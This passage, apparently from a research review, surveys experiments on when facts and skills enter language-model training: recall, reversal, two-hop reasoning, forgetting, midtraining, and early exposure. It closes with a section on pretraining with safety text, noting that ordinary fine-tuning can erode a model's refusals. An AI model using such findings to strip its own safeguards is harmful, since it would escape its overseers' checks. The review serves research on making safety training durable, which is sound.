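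However, not every fact needs rewriting. Varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy on the rest, so a sparsely documented fact can benefit from how the model stored similar facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapted the same biographies, also treats varied text as essential for knowledge that goes beyond memorisation.

### Making memorised facts usable later

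Allen-Zhu and Li's models had been trained only on biographies. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model already pretrained on ordinary text. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a book's author or a person's mother. They trained the model on each fact 20 times in a bare format consisting of the subject, a meaningless symbol that stood for the relation, and the answer. The model then answered 36% of ordinary questions about the facts correctly.

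Wu and colleagues then trained the model for one pass on 50 of the facts, this time using a single normal wording. Its accuracy on facts outside those 50 rose to 76%. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the added training was only in English. Seven other models with up to 14 billion weights improved in the same way.

More memorisation made the second step work better. For facts about authors, three passes of rote learning followed by the 50 examples gave 35% accuracy on new wordings, six passes gave 89%, and ten gave 98%. After ten passes, a single example repeated eight times gave 75%.

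Three differences could explain why this result is better than the 9.7% in the biography experiment. Wu and colleagues put each answer directly after the subject and the symbol, so there was no other text for the model to attach it to. Their model had also learned from pretraining how people ask about mothers and authors, and it had far fewer new facts to learn. The result shows that rote learning alone doesn't prevent later recall, and that a pretrained model can learn to recall facts that were absent from its pretraining.

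How well a model builds on an old fact also depends on how it stored that fact. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a city, and replaced each answer with a random animal. If Europe became "crab", they taught the model that Paris's emblem in a fictional book was a crab, then asked for Munich's emblem. They never stated the rule, so the model could do better than chance only by using what it knew about the two cities.

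Before this fine-tuning, they measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answer. They reduced the activation at the city's name to 16 numbers, z, and fitted a classifier, softmax(Wz + b), that computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible continent and turns the sums into probabilities.

Across 70 relations in each of eleven models, the probe's accuracy correlated strongly with performance on new cities after fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92). The model's own ability to recall the original relation correlated less strongly (0.63 to 0.74), and this correlation fell to 0.40 to 0.58 when Mehri and Schütze controlled for the probe's accuracy. The model's mistakes after fine-tuning also matched the probe's top guesses more often than its own top guesses.

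The evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't vary how readable a relation was to measure the effect. But it fits the biography experiments, where varied wording made attributes both readable from the name and recallable. If the link is causal, the way pretraining presents facts partly determines how well a model can use related facts it learns later.

### Reversing a fact

Early exposure to a fact doesn't help a model recall it in reverse. In the next paper of their series, also from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li asked models to identify a person from the attributes in the biography. Accuracy was close to zero for every model size and training method they tried, even when the models recalled the same facts almost perfectly when given the name. Training the models on reversed questions about half of the people didn't help them answer reversed questions about the other half.

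The exception was pretraining text that already gave the facts in the required order. To predict Halloway's name from his birth date and university, a model needs a sentence that gives those details before his name. Text that gives the name first trains the model to predict the date from the name instead.

Models also failed at other simple operations on stored facts. A model that could recall everyone's birth month perfectly still could not tell, after 25,000 training examples, whether a new person's birth month was even-numbered. It succeeded if it wrote out the month first.

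### Combining two facts

To test whether a model can combine facts, Karmim and colleagues gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. Everyone had five varied, shuffled biographies, the format that had worked best for recall. For one group only, some versions of the pretraining data also included text that combined two facts, such as a sentence giving the birthplace of Halloway's friend.

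They pretrained models with 124 million weights from scratch, then fine-tuned them on one-hop and longer questions about three quarters of the first group. The test questions were about the remaining quarter and about the second group, whose members had never appeared in combined text. The table shows four of the ten conditions:

| Combined facts in pretraining | One-hop, first group | Two-hop, first group | Two-hop, second group |
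|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 83% | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured records | 99% | 76% | 1% |

Models trained without combined text recalled facts almost perfectly but could barely answer two-hop questions. Models with up to 774 million weights did no better, and a model with a different design showed the same pattern. These runs fine-tuned a small set of added weights. When Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a model that had seen no combined text, it reached 99% on two-hop questions in the first group, but its one-hop accuracy on the second group fell to 1%.

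The model may have succeeded in the first group by recalling stored answers instead of combining facts. A pretraining sentence stating that Halloway's friend was born in Ashford already contains the answer, so the model may have stored it as one more fact about Halloway. Consistent with this, the best model answered 76% of two-hop questions overall, but only 60% of those where it could answer both one-hop parts. A model that chained the two facts should have done better on the second set. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the combined text taught associations about particular people instead of a reusable method. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% throughout.

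They describe exposure during pretraining as necessary, but their experiment only compares pretraining with text that combines the facts to pretraining without it. They didn't test adding the same sentences in midtraining or continued pretraining, which might have worked equally well. They did show that practice on two-hop questions about some people doesn't teach a model to combine the facts it has stored about others.

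*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) offers a reason why combining facts is so hard. A language model's layers run in a fixed order for each token. Early layers might work out that Halloway's friend is Crane, but if Crane's birthplace is stored only in those same layers, the model can no longer look it up. It needs a second copy of that fact in a later layer, so that it can compute f₂(f₁(Halloway, friend), birthplace), where f₁ and f₂ are separate stores of facts.

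They tested this by estimating how much information models of different sizes could hold. With N people and R relations between them, storing every fact once takes about N × R × log₂N bits. Storing each fact twice doubles that, and memorising every two-hop answer separately multiplies it by R, which was 17 in their data. Assuming a model can hold about 2 bits per weight, as earlier work had found, the results fit best with storing each fact twice. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the results suggested one copy was enough. The fit is approximate, because their own models held only about 1.6 bits per weight on one-hop questions.

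Language models can struggle to combine facts even when they don't have to recall them. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) put all the necessary facts in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob in the same year as Ann, then ask for Bob's birth year. With three possible years, guessing gives 33% accuracy. The best models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of pretraining, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining, but didn't vary their timing in these runs.

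All these failures occur when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. If it first writes that Halloway's friend is Delia Crane, it has split the two-hop question into two steps, each of which requires recalling only one fact.

### What new facts do to old ones

Learning a fact after pretraining can also damage what the model already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured this using PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the model about each fact with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. If it never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

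The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Once it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the fine-tuning set. Suppose half the set is unknown. If training stops once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, the predicted accuracy is 40.6%. If the model learns every example, the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but only because the model hasn't yet learned most of the new facts.

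Training a language model on unfamiliar facts can make it hallucinate more. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that interference between similar names explains more of this effect than the previously common explanation, which was that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. In their main test, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones. Its accuracy on other facts that it had reliably known before fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, a drop that did not occur without the unknown facts.

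To find what caused the loss of accuracy on real places, researchers taught the model to match invented places to countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, and codes lowered it by at most 4. If the damage came from a habit of answering or from a lack of storage space, the codes should have caused it too.

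They explain the difference with a simple model of memory in which similar names have overlapping internal representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. The probability of forgetting an old fact rises with η√(S/d)/m, where η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and m is the correct answer's original lead over its nearest rival. S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk but not exactly how many the model will lose.

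Most of the damage is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model after one pass of training on known facts, and penalized the new model when its predictions moved away from the copy's. The drop in old knowledge shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty. The order of examples within fine-tuning may also matter. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts near the end reduced hallucination.

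None of these experiments introduced the same new facts during pretraining, so they don't measure how much of the damage is specific to late exposure. But the penalty's success suggests that a developer can add facts late without losing many old ones.

### Activations that encode when a fact was learned

A model's activations may differ between facts it learned early and facts it learned late, even when it recalls both equally well. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on six datasets in sequence. Each dataset contained questions and answers about different historical figures, with random strings replacing their names so that the model could not infer the order from what it had learned in pretraining.

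The researchers then asked a new kind of question about every figure and averaged the activations for each dataset. The six averages fell in the order of training along a line from the first dataset's average to the last's. A linear probe distinguished figures in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including figures it hadn't been trained on. It was less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring datasets. When the researchers replaced the random strings with more natural phrases, accuracy on the first and last datasets was about 80%.

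The signal mostly reflects how recently the model saw the data. Training on an old dataset again moved its average to the recent end of the line, although longer training on a dataset also moved its average in that direction. Recency can't be the whole explanation, because the probe still reached about 63% accuracy after 30 more passes over all six datasets mixed together, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence didn't account for most of the signal.

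This could matter when old and new information conflict. Suppose pretraining text gives Delia Crane's birthplace as Ashford and a later document gives another place. A model could in principle use the signal to favour the later claim or to treat it as suspect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that, after some extra fine-tuning, a model trained on two datasets in sequence could use the signal to report which dataset a name came from, with about 80% accuracy on names not used in that fine-tuning. But they didn't train on contradictory facts or find that models use the signal without such fine-tuning. All six datasets in the study also came after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly the signal would separate pretraining from later stages.

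### Whether rewriting late documents closes the gap

In synthetic continued pretraining, a developer has another model rewrite a small set of new documents many times, then continues pretraining on the rewrites. The biography experiments suggest why this should help with recall, since five shuffled rewrites raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li found that small models can do the rewriting well enough. But their rewrites were part of pretraining, and they warn that waiting until fine-tuning is often too late. They didn't test continued pretraining on rewrites, which falls between pretraining and fine-tuning.

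Documents seen late in training can also replace facts that a model learned early. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning on consistent synthetic documents overwrote long-held beliefs.

Rewriting could in principle help with reversal and combination too, if the new versions put Halloway's name last or state where his friend was born. But the number of combinations grows quickly. In Karmim and colleagues' data, each person has 8 one-hop facts, 16 two-hop facts and 32 three-hop facts, even with only two relations between people. Extra text about combinations can also reduce accuracy on the basic facts. In one condition where it made up 70% of each batch, one-hop accuracy in the second group fell to 40%.

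Late exposure therefore matches early exposure most clearly in storing facts. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned a million invented facts after pretraining without an error. Facts learned late can also be recalled almost as well as early ones if the model ties them to the right name and gets a little practice with ordinary questions, which matters for anyone trying to withhold hazardous knowledge. Early exposure has no advantage on reversal, because a fact stated in only one direction is hard to reverse even when the model saw it in pretraining. It remains unclear whether late exposure can match early exposure when the model must combine facts without writing out its reasoning. Fine-tuning on questions about other people fails, but a fair test would present the same combined text early to one model and late to another.

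## Skills held back until midtraining or fine-tuning

Programming requires more than knowing facts, because a model must write code that was not in its training data. Developers often save code, mathematics and worked reasoning for midtraining or fine-tuning, where a small amount of good data can make up a large share of the training data. Whether this works as well as starting earlier depends heavily on how much the material differs from ordinary web text.

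### Midtraining as a bridge

Liu and colleagues tested which skills benefit from a midtraining stage before fine-tuning. They pretrained Pythia-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of general web text. Partway through, they began replacing some of the web text with one of five specialised mixes, while a control model continued on web text alone. After 128 billion tokens, they fine-tuned each model on a small dataset and measured its loss on held-out examples.

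The largest model gained on code and mathematics, and hardly at all elsewhere:

| Fine-tuning data | Loss without midtraining | Lowest loss with midtraining | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 samples of Python code | 2.174 | 1.888 | 20% code |
| 7,500 school mathematics problems | 0.942 | 0.851 | 12% mathematics |
| 1,000 general instructions | 3.316 | 3.310 | 12% mathematics |
| 13,679 science questions | 1.858 | 1.856 | 5% instructions or 20% question-answering text |

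The 0.286 drop in loss on Python means that the model gave the correct next token a probability about a third higher on average. Midtraining on the wrong subject didn't help, since the mathematics mix left the loss on Python at 2.175. The weak results for instruction data are harder to interpret because that mix supplied only about 2 billion specialised tokens, compared with 23 billion for code.

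Liu and colleagues describe midtraining as a bridge between the general text of pretraining and the narrow text of fine-tuning. They scored the similarity of two datasets by comparing how often each token occurs in them. A midtraining mix's "proximity advantage" is its similarity to the fine-tuning data minus C4's similarity to the same data. The correlation between this advantage and the improvement from midtraining was 0.87 in the smallest models and weaker in larger ones. Token frequencies capture vocabulary and punctuation but not reasoning, so the measure can't distinguish learning to program from becoming familiar with how code looks.

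A good bridge should also reduce forgetting, and a short derivation gives the reason. Let P be the loss on general text and F the loss on the fine-tuning data. For plain gradient descent on F with learning rate η,

increase in P ≤ −η Σ (∇P · ∇F) + Lη [F(start) − F(best)]

Here ∇ marks a gradient, the sum runs over the fine-tuning steps, and L limits how quickly the gradient of P can change as the weights move. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative, because a step that lowers F also lowers P. The second term grows with the distance fine-tuning still has to cover, so midtraining shrinks it by lowering F(start).

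The formula gives only an upper bound on forgetting, and the measured benefit of midtraining varied. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model with 1 billion weights had a C4 loss of 3.018 with mathematics midtraining and 3.134 without it. After fine-tuning on Python, code midtraining changed the loss by only 0.005.

Liu and colleagues also tried continued pretraining on the specialised subject alone. In models with 160 million weights, this lowered the loss on Python from 2.314 to 2.219, while midtraining lowered it to 2.134. Continued pretraining left the model worse at general text than midtraining did, with C4 losses after fine-tuning of 5.369 and 5.079 respectively. Continued pretraining had almost no benefit for mathematics.

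They conclude that a model learns a specialised subject better if its training data continues to include general text. But the midtraining runs introduced code after 12.6 billion tokens, while the continued pretraining runs introduced it after 83 billion, when the learning rate had fallen to about a third of its peak. The continued pretraining model trained on about 45 billion tokens of code, roughly twice as many as the midtrained model, but did worse. Either the late start or the lack of web text could be responsible.

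### Why late data needs a smaller share

The mix with 80% code outperformed the others when Liu and colleagues started it early, so concentrated data is not harmful in itself. When they started it after 105 billion tokens, it did worse than the mix with 10% code, even though it supplied eight times as much code.

Their explanation is a loss of plasticity. In their mathematical argument, each training step has a plasticity factor between 0 and 1 that never rises, so a late stage can move the weights only a limited distance. They assume this decline rather than derive it. A limit on movement would also explain why late code helps less, but not why a larger amount of it does harm.

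The learning rate may account for part of the harm. After 105 billion tokens, it had fallen to about a tenth of its peak, so a model that switched from pure web text to mostly code had to make a large adjustment in small steps. Guo and colleagues (2024), whose work Liu and colleagues cite, also found that models can get worse for a while after switching to a new subject before they recover. With only 23 billion tokens left, the run may end before the model recovers. A 10% mix changes each batch less, so the model has less to recover from.

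Starting early leaves time for both adjustments. In runs with 20% code from early on, the advantage on Python appeared soon after the code was introduced, but the benefit for retaining general text became visible only after about 20,000 of the 61,000 steps. The learning rate changed during all of these runs, so they can't show how much of the interaction would remain at a constant rate.

### Repeating a small corpus from the start

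Some developers have a specialised corpus so small that they must repeat it to include it in pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, researchers at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Some models saw only general text. For others, a specialised corpus of 300 million tokens made up between 0.1% and 5% of the mix, and at 5% the model saw the corpus about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the corpus until its loss on held-out text stopped falling, and kept the best result from a search over learning rates.

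Early exposure helped for all three corpora they tried:

| Corpus | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The last column compares the early-exposed model with one three times its size that saw the corpus only in fine-tuning. The smaller model did better on proofs. The reductions in loss are numerically small, but an ordinary model needed far more pretraining to achieve them. Early exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 4 points on questions about music theory. The researchers estimate that the smaller model becomes cheaper overall after processing about a trillion tokens for users.

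More fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Models without early exposure could train on the corpus for as many passes as helped, but after about five, their loss on held-out text began to rise. They were overfitting, which means memorising the training documents instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. In pretraining, specialised documents make up only a few percent of each batch, and the general text around them seems to limit memorisation. A model that had trained on the music corpus 33 times in pretraining still overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time.

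Early exposure involved far more tokens than fine-tuning did. A 5% share of 200 billion tokens is 10 billion, while five passes in fine-tuning total 1.5 billion. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning exhausts a fixed corpus sooner, not that each token had more effect early. That limit wouldn't apply to someone who could keep finding new documents on the subject.

Repetition eventually causes overfitting in pretraining too. The researchers modelled the loss on unseen specialised documents after T tokens of pretraining as

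L(T) = (A × T^(−b) + C) + G × T^g

The part in brackets is the loss on the training documents, which keeps falling as training repeats them. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen documents, and this gap grows with repetition. A larger share of specialised text speeds up both changes, so the best share falls as the run gets longer. The best share was 10% in runs shorter than 30 billion tokens and 2–5% at 200 billion. After fitting the formula to shares of up to 5%, the researchers correctly predicted that a 10% mix would start to overfit at about 70 billion tokens.

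With a smaller corpus of 30 million music tokens, making music 1% of the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining gave a better model than mixing it in from the start. This late stage used 200 million music tokens, or just under seven passes over the corpus. One of the early mixes, with music as 0.1% of the full 200 billion tokens, repeated the corpus just as often, so it must have done worse because of its timing or lower concentration. With a corpus of 3 million tokens, the same late stage meant about 67 passes, and the model overfitted badly.

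The advantage of early exposure also depends on what else is in the corpus. In a separate experiment, the researchers pretrained small models on English and Japanese text, with or without translated sentence pairs, then fine-tuned all of them on the pairs. Including the pairs in pretraining lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. Related text can apparently provide part of the benefit of early exposure. If so, a model pretrained without a subject will learn it more easily later if the developer keeps related subjects in the corpus than if those are withheld too.

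### Reasoning examples in pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger dose in a larger model. They pretrained models with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. For every model except the baseline, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the mix, or about 200 billion tokens. These came from a large and varied collection, a small set of carefully chosen long solutions, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 4.8 million reasoning examples.

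The table shows average scores when the fine-tuning data came from the small, high-quality set. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the two columns of scores are not comparable with each other:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
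| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the baseline by 4 points, but the baseline still trailed the weakest of the early-exposed models by 3. The gap remained after reinforcement learning, when the baseline averaged 37.9 and the model with both kinds of early data averaged 56.7. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, these two models scored 12% and 45%. There is little else to compare this with because researchers mostly study reinforcement learning in isolation from the pretraining before it, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

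Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot fully replicate what early reasoning data provides, but their experiment shows only that twice as much fine-tuning of this kind was not enough. The learning rate in fine-tuning was 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixtieth of the peak in pretraining, so each late example could change the weights much less. The early data also consisted of questions and answers, which gave the models trained on it extra practice with the format of the tests. No model received the same 200 billion tokens in midtraining, at a higher learning rate than in fine-tuning. That comparison would be more useful to a developer deciding when to add the data.

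Part of the gap may come from damage that fine-tuning did to the baseline. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad sets of exam questions, the baseline averaged 47 after pretraining and 39 after all post-training. The average for the model with both kinds of early data rose from 54 to 65. The test prompts changed between the two measurements, but the baseline's drop alongside the other model's gain suggests that post-training disrupted the baseline's existing abilities more than the other model's.

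The choice of late data mattered more than its quantity. The early-exposed models averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality set, compared with 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large, varied collection. Doubling the varied data barely changed the average and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points.

Some early data had no visible effect until fine-tuning. Adding the high-quality set to the varied collection in pretraining did not change the base model's average score, but the model scored 4 points higher after fine-tuning. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* gives a mathematical account of such delayed effects, in which diverse and balanced pretraining data builds hidden abilities that post-training later activates.

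### Skills that look equal until the next round of training

Feng and colleagues designed their experiment with music and chemistry around a common situation in which a developer trains a model on a skill and a customer then fine-tunes it for another purpose. They use λ for the fraction of the skill's data that the developer also mixes into pretraining, from 0 for none to 1 for one complete pass.

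The benefit of early exposure appeared only after the chemistry training, and it grew steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It appeared with music corpora of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens, the largest of which made up only about 3% of pretraining.

When each model read the music only once in total, the best split between pretraining and a separate music stage depended on whether chemistry training followed. A developer who expects no further training should save all the music for its own stage, while one who expects customers to retrain the model should move some of it into pretraining. Feng and colleagues describe the best split as lying at neither extreme, which holds for a developer who cares about the loss both before and after chemistry training. Judged only by the loss after chemistry training, models kept improving as more of the music moved into pretraining.

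A single choice of learning rate could make either method look better, because fine-tuning at a lower rate causes less forgetting. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with many settings for the second and third stages. For each method, they kept only the models on the frontier, where no other model had a lower loss on both the old skill and the new task. In models with 135 million weights, early exposure improved the frontier in all four sequences tested: music followed by chemistry or instructions, and instructions followed by chemistry or music.

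The benefits of early exposure were less consistent in models with 1 billion weights. Early exposure helped again when music was the first skill. When the first skill was following instructions from FLAN, an older collection, early exposure made no noticeable difference to the trade-off between keeping that skill and learning music, although the models retained more of their ability on general text. Early exposure improved the trade-off when the instructions came from Tulu 3, a newer and broader set.

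Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a public model with 7 billion weights whose pretraining they couldn't change. They used the base model's loss on each of 50,000 instruction examples to measure how familiar the example was, then fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on chemistry. Among examples that this version had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This fits the other results but is weaker evidence, because an unfamiliar example with the same loss as a familiar one must have improved more during instruction training, so it had more improvement to lose.

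### A linear model of early exposure

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a network simple enough that they can work out what it learns. It only multiplies its input by two matrices, W₁ and W₂. They choose the tasks so that the network splits into separate features, each with a strength equal to the product of one number from W₁ and one from W₂. Each task has a target strength for every feature that its inputs activate, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and target strengths.

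Some features have the same target in every task. Others, which we can call contested, have conflicting targets. Specialised features are active only in the data for the new skill. The following numbers are invented, with one feature of each kind:

| Feature | Target in general text | Target in music | Target in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Contested | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialised | Never active | 1.2 | Never active |

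When its weights start near zero, such a network learns its features in order of strength, strongest first, as in Springer and colleagues' model of overtraining. If pretraining lasts long enough to learn two features and uses only general text, the network learns the shared feature (strength 5) and the contested one (strength 0.01). The specialised feature has a strength of zero because nothing in the general text activates it.

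When music makes up a fraction α = 0.1 of pretraining, a specialised feature with strength β = 1.2 in music has an effective strength of αβ = 0.12. The contested feature has an effective strength of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The specialised feature now ranks second, so the network learns it instead of the contested one. If music made up only 4%, the specialised feature would have a strength of 0.048 and the contested one 0.0496, and the network would never learn the specialised feature. A small change in music's share of pretraining can therefore determine whether the network has the feature when pretraining ends.

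The next stage trains both networks on music. If a feature's strength is a × b, the gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so neither can change when both are zero. The network without early exposure therefore can't acquire the specialised feature and adapts to music by raising the contested feature from 0.01 to 1. Its remaining loss on music is 1.2² = 1.44. The network with early exposure raises the specialised feature to 1.2, while its contested feature stays at zero, which leaves a loss of 1² = 1.

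Training on chemistry then returns the contested feature to 0. In the network without early exposure, this raises the loss on music from 1.44 to 2.44. In the network with early exposure, the loss stays at 1, because chemistry never activates the specialised feature and the contested one is already at 0. The two networks' losses on music were fairly similar after music training but are far from similar after chemistry training, as with the language models.

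This result depends on when pretraining stops. If pretraining had lasted long enough for a third feature, the early-exposed network would have learned the contested feature too. Training on music would then have raised that feature to 1, training on chemistry would have returned it to 0, and the loss on music would have risen from 0 to 1, the same increase as in the other network. Early exposure would still have given a lower final loss, but the whole advantage would have been visible before the chemistry stage. The theory can explain a hidden advantage only if early data crowds out features that the model would otherwise distort to learn the new skill. Feng and colleagues didn't look for such features in their language models.

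The paper's formal proof also assumes two conditions that can't both hold. The first limits the specialised feature's strength to less than half the gap between the contested feature's targets in music and in general text. The second requires the specialised feature to outrank the contested one in the mix, which is impossible for a feature that weak. The example above drops the first condition, and the conclusion holds without it.

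The linear model also exaggerates how hard it is to learn something new late in training. In the model, a feature that starts at zero never grows, but a real network's weights are rarely all zero. A feature grows in proportion to its current strength, so one that starts at a thousandth of its target needs only about ten doublings to reach it. The model also has no interactions between features and no overfitting, and it assumes that chemistry has no effect on the specialised music feature. Feng (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, a thesis on the same experiments, calls the theory an illustration of a mechanism and not a proof about modern language models, and leaves open what happens when the first skill and the later task are closely related or in conflict.

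### Replay and dropout as partial substitutes

A developer who can't repeat pretraining can still change how the later stages run, for example by using replay or dropout. Replay mixes general pretraining text into fine-tuning. If a fraction p of the mix is general text, training minimises (1 − p)F + pP, where F and P are again the losses on the fine-tuning data and on general text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) treats replay as a penalty on forgetting because of the pP term. Dropout switches off a random few percent of the network's units at each training step, which reduces the model's reliance on any small group of them.

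Replaying pretraining data can also help a model learn the new skill. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were about the target subject. Replay had the same effect as multiplying the target data by up to 1.87 in fine-tuning and 2.06 in midtraining. It helped more when pretraining had included less of the target data, as we would expect if replay and early exposure have partly the same effect. In models with 8 billion weights, replay improved success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

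In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, replaying general text during fine-tuning did not fully substitute for early exposure to the music corpus. Making general text 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning mix slowed overfitting, but models that first saw the music corpus in fine-tuning still had a higher loss on it than early-exposed models given the same amount of replay. With 10% replay, they also did much worse than early-exposed models with no replay.

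Feng and colleagues applied both methods while the developer was teaching the skill, then left the customer's fine-tuning unchanged. In models with 135 million weights, 1% replay and light dropout each helped the model retain the skill, with or without early exposure. At 1 billion weights, replay alone had little effect on retention, though it helped preserve performance on general text. Dropout improved retention even without early exposure, but the rates they tried often made the larger models worse at general text. Combining early exposure with both methods gave the best trade-off between the old skill and the new task.

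## When safety text enters training and how well refusal lasts

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, by showing it examples of refusals. Later training easily damages this behaviour. Fine-tuning a model only on school mathematics, for example, can make it answer requests it used to refuse. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, mixing a skill's data into pretraining helped the skill survive later fine-tuning. Several groups have tried mixing safety text into pretraining in the same way. This text explains why something is harmful or shows how to decline a request for it.

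The developer also has to decide what to do with the harmful text already in the corpus. Several experiments suggest that a model behaves better if it has seen some of this text than if the developer removes it all.

### Why a model may need to see harmful text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argued for keeping undesirable text in the corpus and labelling it. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens and used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity. In the method that worked best overall, they put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of every sentence, then started the model's output with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally. On two other tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code,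 filtering out undesirable text worked well but reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

They also ran an early test of timing. Some models trained normally for the first 50% or 90% of the tokens and saw the markers only after that. Models that had markers from the start did better and held up better against prompts designed to provoke bad output. For personal information, it took ten rounds of such prompting to make them do as badly as a model given markers late did after one. But markers from the start cover twice as many tokens as markers in the second half, and ten times as many as markers in the last tenth, so the test can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of seeing more marked tokens.

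Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text without any labels. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's activations associated with toxicity and pushes the activations the other way as the model writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic:

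| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The toxic text made the untreated model worse but improved the treated models. The improvement was large with steering and preference optimisation and very small with supervised fine-tuning. Steering worked best at 10% toxic text and less well above that. Weak steering did almost no damage to general language ability in either model.

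Their explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j, where each v is a unit vector in a concept's direction. In a tiny artificial network, a concept with few training examples was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced this. If toxicity shares its direction with harmless concepts, suppressing it disturbs them too. The evidence from the language models themselves is weaker, since linear probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% toxic text than in the clean one.

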